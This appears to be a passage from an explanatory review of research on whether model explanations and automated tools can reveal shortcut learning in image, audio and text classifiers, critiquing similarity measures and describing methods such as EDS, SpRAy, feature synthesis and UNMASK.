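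It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the tag. Two networks that start from different random weights can have different heatmaps even if they learn from the same images and are equally accurate. The obvious check is to compare two normal models with each other. If their heatmaps had a similarity of 0.37 on the same X-rays, a CCM of 0.37 would give no sign that the tag had changed the heatmaps, and the pessimistic conclusion would look sound. If their similarity were 0.80, the same CCM would mean that learning the tag had changed the heatmaps a great deal, and someone used to normal models might have a chance of noticing.

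The published tables don't include this baseline, although the researchers could have computed it from the five models they trained for each condition. They report small standard errors for CCM on the tag models (0.029 or less), but these show how precisely they measured the average, not how much sound models normally differ.

A related problem is that Adebayo and colleagues counted it against heatmaps that FAM, the false alarm measure, was usually higher than CCM. By their own definitions, a low CCM is in a method's favour. FAM might well be higher anyway, because it compares heatmaps of images that contain the same conspicuous tag, so both models' heatmaps can highlight the tag.

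### What a classifier could learn from the explanations

Cardozo and colleagues published a direct challenge at a workshop in October 2022. They first tested the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues on artificial heatmaps whose quality they knew. In their toy task, a network had to tell hearts from ovals, and the planted signal was a stripe. The "ideal" heatmaps for a spurious model put all the relevance on the stripe or, when an image of the spurious-aligned class had no stripe, on the place where it would have been. The ideal heatmaps for a normal model put all the relevance on the shape. The "random" heatmaps were pure noise.

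The ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 on CCM and the random ones 0.996. Anyone relying on the measure would have judged both nearly useless for finding an unknown signal and could hardly have told them apart.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the original study, in which two images of random noise had a similarity of less than 0.00023. The SSIM formula contains small stabilizing constants that can give any two images a high similarity score if their pixel values are small compared with the range the formula assumes. That might explain the discrepancy, but neither paper settles the question. The toy example doesn't invalidate the original CCM scores, which are clearly not stuck near 1, but it does suggest that a similarity score means little without a baseline computed in the same way.

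As an alternative, Cardozo and colleagues proposed the Explainer Divergence Score (EDS), which replaces similarity with a prediction task. They train a classifier to look at an explanation and predict whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. The reasoning comes from information theory. With equal numbers of explanations from each kind of model, the average loss of a good enough classifier, measured in bits, is approximately

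$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\mathrm{spurious}}, P_{\mathrm{normal}})$$

where $P_{\mathrm{spurious}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{normal}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In practice the classifiers were seldom good enough for the approximation to hold, which is why the researchers report accuracy instead. Unlike the 2022 measures, accuracy also means the same thing for heatmaps, concepts and training examples. On the artificial heatmaps, it was 0.823 for the ideal ones and 0.512 for the random ones.

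They then tested real explanations on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted artefacts were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, using new images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and the CCM of the same heatmaps.

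| Dataset | Artefact | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, spurious-aligned class without artefact | Accuracy, other classes without artefact | CCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.799 | 0.837 | 0.590 | 0.877 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.831 | 0.901 | 0.689 | 0.880 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.717 | 0.857 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.828 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.810 |
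| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.984 | 0.846 |

This largely supplies the missing baseline, at least for toy images. The classifier was tested on models it had never seen, so it could not succeed by memorising the quirks of particular networks. The shortcut must have left a systematic trace in the heatmaps, even on images without the artefact. On 3dshapes, CCM was between 0.81 and 0.85, which Adebayo and colleagues would call high similarity, yet the classifier was almost always right. So a high CCM doesn't show that the heatmaps lack information about the shortcut.

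The other types of explanation also beat guessing. Accuracy ranged from 0.675 to 0.887 for influential training examples and from 0.569 to 0.744 for concepts.

The engineer could not easily use any of this. The classifier had learned from 140 models already labelled as spurious or normal, and the spurious ones all relied on the same artefact as those in the test. Its training data did not describe the stripe, but included many examples of how relying on a stripe changes a heatmap. A test closer to her problem would train the classifier on models that rely on squares or stripes, then try it on models that rely on something else. Cardozo and colleagues also say that people often cannot see the information the classifier used. On 3dshapes, the heatmaps of images from unaffected classes contained no obvious sign of a shortcut, although the classifier identified the spurious models almost perfectly.

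Their results therefore contradict the 2022 paper if it is read as claiming that the explanations contain nothing useful about unknown signals. They are compatible with the weaker claim that a person looking at the explanations would probably miss the problem.

### Heatmaps of images that contain the signal

The 2022 study tested only four feature attribution methods, all based on gradients, so its results might not apply to other methods. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, cite it as part of an inconclusive body of evidence and test a wider range. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added an artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images. The artefact was a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the picture.

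Two methods did best. SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of an image contributes to the output, was extremely good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines. Attri-Net had the most balanced results. It is a different kind of classifier rather than a post hoc method, and it produces a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on those maps. The engineer has been handed a finished ResNet-50, so she could not apply Attri-Net to her model.

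The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backprop highlighted the artefact about equally whether or not the model relied on it, which agrees with the false alarms in the 2022 study.

Sun and colleagues describe the artefact as unknown, but computing their scores requires knowing it. One score is the share of the artefact's pixels that rank in the image's top 10% for relevance. The other compares an image's heatmaps with and without the artefact, which should differ clearly if the method is good. They computed both scores only on images where adding the artefact changed the model's prediction. They did not test the methods with people, leaving that to future work. Their conclusion that SHAP and Attri-Net can "reliably identify faulty model behavior" therefore applies to users who already have the right images and know where to look. The results don't show whether the engineer would notice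 a tag she had never thought about.

The 2022 study also left out models that rely on a signal only partly, and the varying percentages don't fill that gap. They cover only images whose prediction flips, where the artefact was decisive, and leave out images where it only made a diagnosis more likely.

A similar test gave more discouraging results. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted hidden flaws in image classifiers so that a particular visual feature triggered an unrelated label. They then tested 16 feature attribution methods on images containing a trigger and measured how well each heatmap matched the trigger's location. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in an image without using the classifier.

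These were favourable conditions, because a user who doesn't know about a trigger may have no image that contains it. An implanted flaw also differs from a working shortcut because it produces wrong answers. Still, if a heatmap is no better than an outline drawing at locating a feature known to control the output, it is unlikely to reliably reveal features nobody suspects.

Independent work also supports the finding on blur. In a 2021 assessment cited by Adebayo and colleagues, Yilun Zhou and others tested several attribution methods on visible and non-visible artefacts and found them ineffective for the non-visible ones. The noise artefact on 3dshapes is a partial counterexample, since a classifier could detect reliance on it from heatmaps with an accuracy of 0.987, so a trained program can sometimes detect what people find hard to see in a heatmap.

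### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Adebayo and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that the problem might need "a completely different paradigm of methods". They also said it was unclear whether their findings would extend beyond images. Several newer methods are designed to reduce the need to suspect a shortcut in advance, and some of them apply to sound or text.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a flawed model can have sensible heatmaps for images that lack the signal. Without prior knowledge, a user would have to examine many heatmaps to be reasonably sure that the model was sound. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method from 2019, groups similar heatmaps from many images so that a person can look at a few clusters instead. In an example with handwritten digits,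 half of the zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the model recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape.

Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked less well on harder cases, namely complex features and data in which very few images broke the link between the signal and the class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that cites the 2022 study, says that detecting shortcuts with standard explanation software is still challenging, particularly when the shortcuts are complex. It also notes that detection methods based on explanations rely on the assumption, rarely stated, that explanations can reveal shortcuts.

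Casper and colleagues tried methods that don't need the right image. These feature synthesis methods generate pictures that push a model towards a chosen output, and the user looks for anything odd in them. The engineer might generate pictures that strongly suggest grade 2 arthritis to the model and find letter-like shapes in them. The researchers tested how well seven existing methods helped people identify the implanted triggers, and added two methods of their own. The synthesis methods did better than feature attribution despite using less information, but the researchers concluded that synthesis still had much room for improvement.

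In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (September 2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes used language models to name possible shortcuts. They trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. In one version of the data, every clip of the target sound also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and in the other version none did.

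Their method works in four steps:

1. It silences or masks short segments of a clip to find out which ones affect the classifier's output most.
2. It keeps the most important segments, and six audio-language models describe what can be heard in them.
3. A language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts.
4. It keeps a concept only if at least three of the six audio models led to it.

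The researchers separately checked which shortcuts the classifiers had learned by testing them with and without the second sound. For liquids, average recall (the share of clips classified correctly, averaged over target and other clips) fell from 0.847 to 0.579 without the accompanying speech. By this test, four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. The method clearly identified three of these shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For birds, where the shortcut was wind, it produced only "continuous sound". Its output for the dog classifier, which had not learned the clock shortcut, didn't include clocks.

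Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they counted only the five sounds they had paired with the targets. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" alongside applause. The researchers traced the beeps to music cut off by the masking, and the explosions to audio models misclassifying applause. Crowd noise was common in the clips and could be a real shortcut that nobody had planted. A user who didn't know the answer would have had to investigate all three. The study did not test whether people can tell which sounds on such a list are real shortcuts.

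The audio method suggests what a classifier may be using, but doesn't check each suggestion by changing the input. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) includes that check for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as code that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier becomes less confident in the label that the pattern predicts.

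They tested the method on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The method selected ten patterns, including two well-known ones: shared words suggest that the second sentence follows, and negation suggests a contradiction. The editing test confirmed that a classifier based on the language model BERT relied on nine of the ten and that one based on RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. A search of the data alone would have wrongly flagged it, because it was strongly associated with its label (an odds ratio of about 10) but the editing test did not show that either classifier relied on it.

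The test confirmed none of the 13 candidate patterns examined in film reviews and similar texts. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because the patterns were opinion words, and the task was to recognise opinions.

The editing test resembles the spurious score from the 2022 study, which also changes the input and watches the prediction, but here the suspected shortcut comes from a language model. That makes UNMASK more a way around the problem Adebayo and colleagues described than a rebuttal of their work. Neither UNMASK nor the audio study cites their paper. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a similar method for images, SpurLens (2025), which tests models that handle both images and text by comparing their accuracy when a cue is present and when it is absent. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this measures a correlation and doesn't show that the cue caused the change.

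Searching for shortcuts automatically has limits too. In a dataset of online comments where human annotators had labelled eight identity groups, UNMASK found patterns for six without access to the labels, but missed "male" and "female". It also cannot find a shortcut that can't be written as a true-or-false rule about the text, such as a topic or a style of writing. In an audit of 100 edits, six failed to preserve the correct label. Because the method often removes several patterns at once, the measured effect can overstate how much the classifier relies on any one of them.
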